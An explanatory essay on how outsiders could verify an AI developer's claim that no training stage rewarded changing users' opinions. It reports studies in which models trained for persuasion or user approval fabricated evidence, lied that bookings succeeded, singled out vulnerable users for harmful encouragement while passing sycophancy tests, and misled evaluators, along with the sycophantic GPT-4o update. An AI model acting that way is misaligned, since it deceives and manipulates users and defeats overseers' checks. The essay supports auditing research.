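# Verifying developers' claims about how an AI model was trained: the case of rewards for changing users' opinions

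## What the claim says and what would have to be checked

Companies that build AI models publish statements about how they trained them, including what data they used, what they filtered out, and what they trained the model to do. Outsiders can rarely check these statements. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) observe in *ExclaveFL* that developers make such claims without proof, and that people typically accept them based on the developer's reputation. Verification aims to give people evidence for the claims so that they don't have to rely on reputation.

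Suppose a company offers a chatbot that people consult on moral and political questions, such as whether to report a friend's tax fraud or how to vote in a referendum on assisted dying. The company says that no stage of the model's training rewarded it for changing what users believe. Users have reason to care whether this is true, because a model trained to win people over would be a poor adviser on such questions. But the claim is about past events inside the company's data centres, and nobody can settle it by asking the chatbot.

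### Where rewards enter training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training, pretraining and post-training.

In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make it better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The text itself supplies the right prediction, so nobody scores the model's answers and rewards are not normally used at this stage.

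Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects example conversations and trains the model to imitate them. The code for this stage also contains no reward, but the choice of examples can have the same effect as one. If the company kept only conversations after which users reported a new opinion, it would in effect have given each kept conversation a reward of 1 and each discarded conversation a reward of 0.

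Reinforcement learning (RL) post-training uses rewards explicitly. The model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from several sources. Human raters may compare pairs of answers, and the developer can use their choices (preference data) to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer and then scores the outputs. Alternatively, a grader, meaning a program or a language model with written instructions, can score the outputs in place of human raters. For maths and code, the grader can check the answer against a known solution, a method called RL with verifiable rewards. Some developers also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights directly from the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The raters' choices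 still influence the model much as scores would, so any check should include them.

Real training runs have more steps than this outline suggests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published every stage, data point and checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training). Training the base model took three stages, and supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RL followed. The RL stage covered general chat as well as maths and code, and some of its prompts came from domains with no verifiable answer. Training described as using "verifiable rewards" may therefore include scores that did not come from an answer key.

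There is also no standard order for the training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes language models, lists DPO before RL for one open model, OLMo 2 7B, and RL before DPO for another, Apertus 1.5 8B, which then went through a further "alignment" stage. An outsider therefore cannot find a missing stage by comparing a company's list with a standard template.

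### What counts as a reward for opinion change

A reward for opinion change is any training signal, intended or accidental, that is higher because a real or simulated person came to believe something different. Most of the difficulty is in determining whether the change in opinion caused the higher score. The training rewarded opinion change if the same answer would have scored lower had the person's opinion stayed the same.

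The same test in symbols: let *r(x, y, b)* be the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* when the person ends up with belief *b*, and let *b₀* be the belief the person started with. The training rewards opinion change if, for some new belief *b₁*,

*r(x, y, b₁) > r(x, y, b₀)*.

Training rewards a model for changing opinions if the model's score depends on whether someone's opinion changed. For example, a grader might read a conversation with a simulated voter and award a point if the voter ends by switching sides, which would be a deliberate reward for opinion change. Ratings can also carry such a reward without anybody planning it, if raters give higher scores to answers that won them over. But suppose a rater thinks that 17 × 6 is 112, and the model changes the rater's mind by answering 102. If a program scored that answer by comparing it with a key, the score would have been the same had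 the rater not been persuaded, so this is not a reward for opinion change.

The definition is broad enough to cover a company that trains a maths tutor and rewards it when a simulated pupil ends up with fewer mistaken beliefs about fractions, which few people would object to. A developer could narrow its statement to moral and political questions, but then someone has to decide which conversations are moral or political, and an outsider would need to check that decision too.

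A model's ability to persuade is easy to confuse with a reward for changing opinions. Pretraining text contains many sermons, op-eds and closing speeches, and a model can learn to argue well from these without ever being rewarded for convincing anyone, so a persuasive chatbot does not prove the company's statement false. The statement could also be false even if the chatbot is unpersuasive, because a reward used in training can have little effect.

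Users may change their minds even if the model was never rewarded for changing them. People who ask about a referendum and learn what the proposed law contains may well vote differently. A survey that found large shifts of opinion among the chatbot's users would be a reason to look harder at its training, but it would not definitively show how responses were scored. The company's claim is about what the training procedure rewarded, and only evidence about that procedure bears on it directly.

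### Why the statement is hard to prove

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) brought the idea of a verifiable claim into discussions of AI development in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. This standard is looser than mathematical proof because most claims about AI development will never be certain, but evidence can make them more or less likely. The evidence can come from institutions (such as outside audits), software (such as logs of what happened during development) or hardware (such as secure chips). Brundage and colleagues also warn that not all important claims can be verified.

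One reward log from one training run would be enough to disprove the chatbot company's statement, if it showed a reward for changing users' opinions. The statement is harder to confirm because it covers every run that shaped the model, and the training process is private. Even if a thousand logs showed no such reward, one that did might not have been handed over.

An outsider also has to account for many runs. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage of Olmo 3 several times with different settings, and during the middle stage of base training they ran two jobs in parallel and merged the results. A model's history therefore branches and merges. An abandoned experiment does not make the company's statement about the released model false, but an outsider has to establish that the company abandoned the experiment.

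The statement is easier to examine in four parts. This is a working division for this question only and does not come from the auditing literature.

- Completeness: every training stage is on the company's list.
- Content: none of the listed stages rewarded opinion change.
- Binding: the released weights came from those stages.
- Persistence: the model in use is still that model.

Each can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the company's list starts from a checkpoint it calls its base model, but that checkpoint had already been through an experiment that rewarded it for shifting a simulated voter's opinion. The list is then incomplete and the company's statement is false, even though no listed stage rewarded changing opinions, the listed stages do turn that checkpoint into the released weights, and the chatbot still runs on those weights. Distillation, the practice of training a "student"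 model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", raises a related problem, because a company could list all of the student's own stages while leaving out a teacher that had learned to persuade for reward.

The claim fails on content most plainly when the list is complete and the weights match, but one grader's instructions gave extra credit if the user "comes round by the end". The company may not know this, because a contractor could have written those instructions two years earlier, among hundreds of others.

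Binding fails if the company trained two candidates, kept complete and clean records for one, and released the other. This can happen without fraud. A product team might choose the second candidate in the last week because it answered faster, while the documentation team continued to describe the first.

As for persistence, suppose the whole claim was true on the day of release. Six weeks later, the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on user feedback, or a deployer (an organisation that builds a product on someone else's model) trains it further on conversations that ended with the user signing a petition. The claim is still true of the original weights, but people are now using different ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks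 for this sort of reason.

All four parts have to hold at once, so the doubts about each one compound. Someone who is 90% confident of completeness, and 90% confident of each later part given the ones before it, should be only about 66% confident of the whole (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Strong evidence on content does little good if the only evidence of completeness is the company's word.

### What an outsider may be able to see

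How much anyone can check depends on what they can reach. For the present question it makes sense to separate five levels of access.

| Access | What the outsider has | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Model cards, technical reports, legal filings | The company's own account of any of the four parts |
| Queries to the model | Answers to questions of the outsider's choosing | Present behaviour; some signs of a later change |
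| Weights | The model file itself | Persistence, by comparing files; content only by inference |
| Training records | Data, code, settings, rewards, checkpoints | Content of the listed stages; binding, if someone can recompute parts of the run |
| Presence during training | Sight of runs as they happen | Completeness, as far as the outsider sees all the computers |

Querying the model is the easiest check to arrange, but it provides the least evidence about this claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model lacks a hidden objective, because a model that conceals the objective during testing produces the same results as one that never had it. Their argument concerns a model's current objectives. Claims about how a model was trained are harder still to verify this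 way, because two models with different training histories could behave alike even if neither conceals anything.

The term "white-box access" can mislead on this point because it has more than one meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after an incident, includes the training data and the whole training pipeline. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for full access to a model's activations, gradients and logits, which are computed from the finished weights. An evaluator with the second kind of access could study the model for months without seeing any of the rewards used to train it. When a company announces that outsiders had white-box access, it is useful to ask whether they saw the reward scores and the data that produced them.

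Checking the claim requires training records, but it is hard to prove that the records describe the training that took place. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of training data as an unsolved problem. According to the survey, showing that a dataset contains no harmful material is not enough, because the developer may have trained on a different one. The survey describes a 2023 protocol by Choi and colleagues in which a prover (the party making the claim) tries to convince a verifier (the party checking it) that particular weights resulted from training on particular data. The protocol can miss small additions of harmful data, and it requires the prover to disclose data, weights and code. It also does not apply when the data are not fully known before training begins. This excludes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes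 much of its own training material during training and where a reward for changing opinions would most likely be used. The survey also lists the verification of training procedures and the tracking of updates after release as unsolved.

Some of this has changed since their survey. Guo and colleagues built a system in which hardware signs a record of each step during training, which reduces speed by less than 12%. They designed it for federated learning, in which several organisations jointly train one model without pooling their data, not for the RL post-training of a commercial chatbot. Full releases such as Olmo 3 let anyone read the reward data. Even then, as Guo and colleagues note, repeating the whole training process might not produce the same weights, because training involves some randomness.

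Methods for checking completeness, that is, whether a developer has disclosed every training run, have advanced least. In their 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of audit and concede that the lower two would not detect undisclosed runs. The higher two were not yet feasible when they wrote. Even at the third level, their sample conclusion rules out only undisclosed runs above an agreed size. All post-training for the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model took about nine days out of 56, including repeated runs, so a threshold meant to catch the training of whole new models could easily miss a short run that rewarded persuasion.

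The closest real counterpart to the chatbot company's statement dates from November 2026, when OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, assess several claims from inside the company. One of them, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is also a negative statement about what training encouraged: "Training did not incentivize subversion." According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, Apollo is to see results of RL runs with their rewards and to query intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. This gives Apollo access to content, but it would not see a run outside the agreed scope.

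## How training comes to reward opinion change

An evaluator who sees a company's rewards, as Apollo is to see some of OpenAI's, still needs to know what a reward for opinion change looks like. It can enter training by three routes:

- Direct: the developer measures what a person believes before and after a conversation and uses the difference as the reward.
- Indirect: the reward is approval, continued use or a purchase, any of which a changed opinion can raise.
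- Inherited: raters or graders preferred answers that had moved them, and the developer trained the model on their choices.

A developer who takes the direct route knows it, but the other two routes can arise without anyone planning them or recording users' beliefs. An auditor therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on finding the word "belief" in the code.

### Tracing the path from reply to reward

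One such test uses a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a chatbot, one node stands for the reply, another for the reward, and others for whatever lies between them, such as the user's opinion. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that a diagram allows an incentive to control some variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. For opinions, the path is:

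reply → user's later opinion → reward.

Training rewards opinion change only if the reply affects the user's opinion and that opinion affects the reward. If a program scores the reply against an answer key, the reply may change the user's mind, but the user's opinion doesn't affect the reward. The reward can also depend on an opinion that the reply doesn't affect. For example, people who already favour assisted dying might give more thumbs-ups whatever the chatbot tells them. The reward then depends on the opinion they held before the conversation, which no reply can change.

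Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts shape the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks, so the path exists. For instance, the system might earn more reward by showing posts that stir strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. They propose scoring each post by the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that the system earns nothing by changing the user's opinions.

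The theorem shows where an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and the person drawing the diagram has to know which arrows to include. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data or training. The chatbot company's statement would still be false in that case.

### A thumbs-up that favours the converting reply

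Suppose users who lean towards voting no ask the company's chatbot about the referendum on assisted dying. Reply A explains what the law would allow and gives the main arguments on each side. Reply B argues for voting yes. The reward is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise, and nobody asks the users how they will vote. The percentages below are invented.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the user switches to yes | 10% | 40% |
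| Chance of a thumbs-up from a user who switches | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a thumbs-up from a user who does not | 60% | 50% |
| Expected reward | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Expected reward if opinions were as after reply A | 0.63 | 0.54 |

The expected rewards come from weighting the two groups of users:

Reply A: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.63

Reply B: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.66

Users who keep their opinion like reply B less than reply A. Reply B still gets a higher reward overall, because it changes more users' opinions and those users give high ratings. RL would therefore push the model towards reply B, even though users' beliefs are not part of the reward.

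The last row shows that reply B leads only because of its effect on users' opinions. The row combines reply B's text with the opinions users would have had after reading reply A, so only 10% switch. The expected reward falls to 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.54, well below reply A's.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this kind of calculation into a training method. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately, and they suggest political beliefs as a possible example. Their path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would under some default action. With reply A as the default, the model would train on the last row of the table and learn to prefer reply A. A cruder version freezes opinions at their starting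 point, which gives reply A a score of 0.60 and reply B a score of 0.50.

In a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences drifted even when the system chose articles at random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. A developer could therefore remove all of the incentive to change users' opinions and still release a system that changes them.

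Showing that a path exists is also easier than measuring how much reward came through it. The table gave the percentages, so we could calculate the amount with a few lines of arithmetic. But Farquhar and colleagues explain that in a real conversation of many turns, experiments alone cannot generally isolate the effect along one path, so the auditor would need a simulator or further assumptions.

### When the reward is the change in belief

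Several research groups have directly rewarded models for changing a listener's opinion, using a second language model as the listener. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained small models, including one with 3 billion parameters, to argue for claims from debate websites and similar collections. The listener chose one of several positions on the claim, from opposition to support. The reward was the persuader's payoff from that choice, minus the payoff it could expect from the listener's starting belief. The payoff rose as the listener moved towards the target position and did not depend on whether the claim was true. The trained 3-billion-parameter model became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and part of the gain carried over to other listener models.

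An experiment from October 2026 looked more closely at what models learn to do for such a reward. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used 1,221 trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, held between 1674 and 1913. The model in training played the prosecutor. It had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model, which reported after each turn how likely it was to convict. The reward was

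*r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f*,

where *μ₀* is the juror's starting belief, *μ₃* the belief after the third turn, and *r_f* a score for correct formatting.

With a stubborn juror whose belief started at 0.1, a hundred training steps raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger Qwen3-8B. The largest possible shift was 0.9. Both models also made up more evidence, although nobody had instructed them to lie. They fabricated about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. Fabrication also rose when the researchers gave the trained models different tasks, persuading a buyer to view a house and a patient to follow nutrition advice.

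Some of the fabrication may have been confusion, since models from later in training were worse at spotting made-up claims when the researchers asked whether those claims were true. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both played the juror and counted the fabrications, so a fault in how it reads evidence could affect both results. A human juror might have noticed more of the fabrications.

Belief does not have to appear in the conversation for a developer to reward it. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, read it from the listener model's output probabilities. After each turn they made a temporary copy of the conversation and put three yes-or-no questions to the listener, including whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. They subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes" for each question,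 averaged the results to get a belief score *B*, and rewarded the persuader by

*r = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2*

for turn *t*. They then discarded the copy. A further reward depended on the listener's final decision, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection.

The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn belief reward. The questions used to measure the listener's beliefs never enter the transcript, so an auditor would find evidence of the measurement in the reward code and the scores, but not in any of the training run's conversations.

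Simulated listeners may be easier to persuade than real people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 UK adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift the user's opinion most. This raised the persuasive effect of two open models by an average of 2.32 percentage points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. For commercial models, which their developers had already post-trained, the effect rose by only 0.63 points.

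Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned the open models on 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment, which added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. That fine-tuning would still make the chatbot company's statement false, because it used conversations selected for their persuasiveness. Picking among 12 replies worked much better but left the chatbot's weights unchanged. A company could use this procedure to choose every reply for its power to change opinions and still truthfully say that no stage of the chatbot's training rewarded opinion change. An outsider should therefore ask how the product selects replies as well as how the company trained the model.

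### Approval and payment as rewards

Money is the most concrete indirect reward for changing opinions. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (January 2026) trained a system to solicit donations from simulated people. The reward combined signs that the person meant to agree, the amount donated, and a penalty if the person later changed their mind. The penalty reduced retractions and slightly raised donations. Someone who was already willing to give may donate, so the amount alone does not prove that the system changed anyone's opinion. The penalty is more revealing because it gives the system a reason to keep people from reconsidering.

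Most chatbots collect ratings from users. The standard experiment on what a model can learn from ratings is two years old and used small models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users, who responded with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on those ratings, had it talk to more users, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

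Not all four settings rewarded opinion change. When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view they already held, even an extreme one. Users gave it higher ratings for this without changing their minds.

In the advice setting, changing a user's opinion did lead to reward. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. Their booking setting was less contrived. The booking tool failed without users being able to see it, and the model learned to tell them that their trip was booked. Users who believed this gave a thumbs-up.

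In a further experiment, only 2% of users were willing to reward harmful encouragement, and the model learned to identify them. It encouraged behavior such as drug use in these users but gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. An average over all users could easily hide such a pattern, so an auditor would want to see rewards broken down by kind of user.

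The obvious fixes did not work reliably. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training data, but even at 75% of the data it had little effect on the harmful behaviour. They also used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling. Finding a filter in a company's training pipeline is therefore weak evidence that the reward no longer depended on what users came to believe.

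All of these users were simulated. The best-documented case with real users is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering people.

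OpenAI says it trains its models with several weighted reward signals at once. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model handled memory and more recent data, so the ratings were one of several possible causes.

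Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results. Those results came partly from thumbs-up ratings, so the release test shared a weakness with the training reward. If users like being agreed with, scores on both will rise as the model becomes more agreeable.

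In the GPT-4o case, real users' approval was part of the reward, and its effects surprised the developer. The case does not show that the reward favoured changing opinions, because OpenAI reports no measurements of what users believed, and a chatbot that agrees with everything can leave their opinions unchanged. But it can also make users more certain of what they already suspect, and turning a suspicion into a conviction is a kind of opinion change that the company's statement ought to cover.

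It is also unclear from OpenAI's two posts whether the company trained earlier versions of the model on such ratings. The first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how OpenAI teaches its models in general, and says that this update "focused too much on short-term feedback". The later post describes the ratings as an additional signal that the update introduced.

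### Preferences that raters pass on

Paid raters read answers too, and the answers can change their opinions. Suppose 100 raters compare the two referendum replies from the table. Reply B persuades 40 of them, and 32 of those prefer it. Of the other 60, 24 prefer it, so Reply B wins by 56 votes to 44. If it had persuaded nobody and all 100 had voted like the 60 it didn't persuade, it would have lost by 40 to 60. A reward model trained on many comparisons like this one would learn to score one-sided advocacy higher.

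In the RL stage that follows, the reward model scores the replies and no person reads them. A diagram of that stage alone therefore contains no path through anyone's later belief, and the causal test detects no problem. The path ran through the raters, perhaps months earlier, so an auditor has to extend the diagram back to when they made their choices. The same applies to DPO, which trains the model directly on those choices.

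For the recommender rewarded for clicks, replacing real clicks with predicted ones removes the incentive to change users' opinions only if the predictions reflect what users would have clicked on with their original opinions. Everitt and colleagues warn against a predictor whose predictions include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. They suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would receive if the user saw that post alone.

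There is some evidence that training on raters' judgements can teach a model to persuade raters. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which such training led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. The evaluators came to believe that wrong answers were right and scored them accordingly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy similarly describes models that exploit evaluators' quirks instead of giving better answers.

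Raters offer one protection that users don't. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the particular rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. That protection weakens when raters have long conversations with the model and reveal something about themselves.

### Whether teaching counts

Good teaching also changes opinions, and a company could fairly point out that nobody should want a chatbot whose users never learn anything. But rewarding accuracy is different from rewarding agreement, and the difference shows when the user's belief is false.

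A reward for agreement would give the model a point for any answer accepted by the rater who got 17 × 6 wrong, even a wrong one. One way to tell the two rewards apart is to reverse the conclusion the model has to argue for. If persuading the listener still earns the same reward, the developer is rewarding agreement. Cheng and You's payoff would behave this way, since it ignored whether the claim was true. So would the Old Bailey reward, which rose with the juror's belief in guilt however weak the evidence was.

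The maths tutor that is rewarded when its pupil's beliefs are correct falls between the two, because an answer key determines which beliefs are correct. A company could reasonably defend using this reward, but it could not truthfully claim that it doesn't reward changing users' opinions unless the claim excluded questions with a known answer.

Moral and political questions seldom have agreed answers. Farquhar and colleagues say there may be no well-defined ethical ranking of people's beliefs, and that writing one down might itself be wrong. A developer who rewarded the chatbot for moving users towards "better informed" views on assisted dying would need someone to decide which views those were. The reward might look like the tutor's in the code but depend entirely on that person's politics.

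Honest arguments can also earn a reward for agreement. Across 8,800 simulated trials, Wei and colleagues found that logical argument, false information and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. They then trained the models with a penalty for each dishonest or coercive tactic. After 200 steps, the number of such tactics had fallen by more than half in both models, though the juror's belief also shifted less than without the penalty. A company that added this penalty would probably get a more honest persuader, but its training would still reward opinion change.

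An auditor also can't assume that a chatbot that makes many factual claims is only teaching. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive instruction was to give people facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so some of the apparent information people were responding to was false.

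Carroll and colleagues suggest another possible way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, which is to ask whether the person can tell that the system is trying to influence them. Covert influence takes away the chance to resist that people have when they know they are hearing an argument. In its statement, however, the company denies rewarding either persuasion or manipulation.

The hardest cases arise when a user learns a fact and changes an opinion because of it. For example, a voter reads in the model's reply that the proposed law requires two doctors to approve each request, switches to yes, and gives the reply a thumbs-up. If the voter would have given the same rating while still intending to vote no, the change of vote did not increase the model's reward. But learning the fact also changed what the voter believed, and that change may have led to the thumbs-up. Whether the company's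 statement is true in this case depends on whether "what users believe" includes facts about the law or only views on how to vote. Carroll and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which the result of a causal analysis depends on how the analyst divides a person's mind into separate variables.

A score labelled "accuracy" may depend on persuasion. When a person or a language model judges accuracy by reading the reply, a convincing mistake may score as well as the truth, as it did with the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study. Persuasion cannot raise the score if a program compares the answer with a key. An auditor therefore has to find out how the grader assigned scores to know whether a company rewarded accuracy or persuasiveness.

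## What developers' documents and legal filings disclose

The easiest way to find out how a developer scored a model's answers is to read what the developer has published. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's training, test results and risks. Some also publish a specification of how they want their models to behave. EU law now requires several other documents, some of which only regulators and business customers can read.

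### What companies publish about rewards

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says that its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 went through "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. It adds that the training data "may also include user data from feedback or bug reports", as well as data users have explicitly permitted for training.

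The word "may" leaves open whether Anthropic used any feedback. If it did, the feedback could have served as ordinary training text, a way to choose good examples, or a reward.

Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, is more definite. It lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text in the training corpus, so Anthropic did train this model on somebody's preferences. But the summary groups this data with software code, prose and mathematical data, and gives one combined size of more than 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Readers can't tell from this entry who the raters were, what instructions they had, or whether the answers they preferred had changed their minds.

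OpenAI says that the alignment improvements in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, range from its pretraining data to "our grading during reinforcement learning". This confirms that OpenAI changed how it scored outputs, but OpenAI does not disclose what now earns a higher score or who does the scoring. In 2025, OpenAI was more specific about the user ratings behind its GPT-4o update, but only after withdrawing the update.

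The same episode shows that a specification can prove little about rewards. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, had included an instruction not to be sycophantic since February 2025, two months before the company released a markedly sycophantic model. This could happen without anyone lying, because the specification described the behaviour OpenAI wanted while the rewards encouraged different behaviour. Anthropic likewise asks Claude in its constitution not to manipulate people, which is good evidence of what Anthropic intends but weaker evidence of what its graders and raters rewarded.

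### How much companies disclose about training

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of companies, scoring 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the scoring, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made several others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

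Companies were much more open about how they want their models to behave than about how they trained them. They earned 67% of the available points for disclosing their policies on model behaviour, 31% for disclosing how they acquired training data and 15% for disclosing what the data contained. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 33% on data acquisition and 0% on data content, while OpenAI's o3 scored 8% and 0%.

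Several indicators come close to covering rewards. Two of them are whether the company discloses every stage of training and whether it describes each stage's objective. Only about half the companies met these two, fewer than in earlier years. Anthropic's Claude 4 met neither, since it earned at most three of the 34 points for the resources that go into building a model, and its points for data acquisition account for all three. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed which tasks they had optimised for in post-training. Seven also disclosed which other models theirs was derived from, which would reveal a teacher model used for distillation.

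IBM earned all 34 points for its Granite 3.3 model, so commercial pressure does not rule out this kind of openness. But even IBM's score wouldn't show whether a model had been rewarded for changing users' opinions. The indicators on data sources cover only the five largest sources of each kind by volume, and a few thousand conversations chosen for their persuasiveness could easily fall outside the top five. A company could also accurately describe a training stage's objective as raising the score from a reward model trained on human preferences, and readers would still not know what the raters had preferred.

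Two newer scorecards cover more models. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applied 24 requirements on pretraining to 41 openly released models or groups of models. Those with open weights met 5.19 of the requirements on average, while those classed as open source or reproducible met 16.07, so publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily mean publishing how it was trained. The requirements don't cover post-training, where most rewards are used. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the documentation criteria in the EU AI Act. The average was 64.1%, and the openly documented Apertus 70B scored highest, at 90.5%. The models and questions were different from the Index's, so the higher average doesn't show that companies had become more open.

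All of these scores count what companies have published, whether or not it is true, so a high score is not evidence of good conduct. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores how well companies disclose changes to models after release, warns that a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

### How many published claims can be checked

Two studies at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, looked at individual claims. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to measure how reproducible each claim was. Only 21%, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was incompletely described, or readers lacked access to the context in which the developer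 ran the evaluation.

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, used a three-point scale to rate the support for 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmark project. Mahule found 38.1% of them well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. The well-supported share was lowest for safety claims, at 26.3%. The two studies' headline figures are compatible, because the studies sampled different documents and a claim can probably be well supported even if a reader cannot reproduce it.

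Both samples were small, and 61 claims can't represent everything that developers publish. Still, the chatbot company's statement would have all three of the problems Chaudhury identified. It's unclear whether "changing what users believe" includes teaching them facts. The company hasn't explained how it searched its training for such rewards, and outsiders have no access to the reward logs. Unlike a claim about past rewards, many of the claims in system cards concern test results, which outsiders with access to the model can at least try to repeat.

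The company could fix the first two problems by writing a better statement. It might list the model's post-training stages with their dates, name the source of the reward in each, and state that the company excluded ratings from any conversation about politics. An employee or auditor could then look for a single stage, date or rating that contradicts the statement. Access would remain a problem, as it was for *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), an audit of what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about monitoring their models' written reasoning. The paper recommends repeating the audit with more access than public documents allow, through evaluators inside the companies or an independent verification organisation.

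### What the law requires developers to write down

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind most chatbots, to prepare three documents relevant to training. The documents differ in content and in who may read them.

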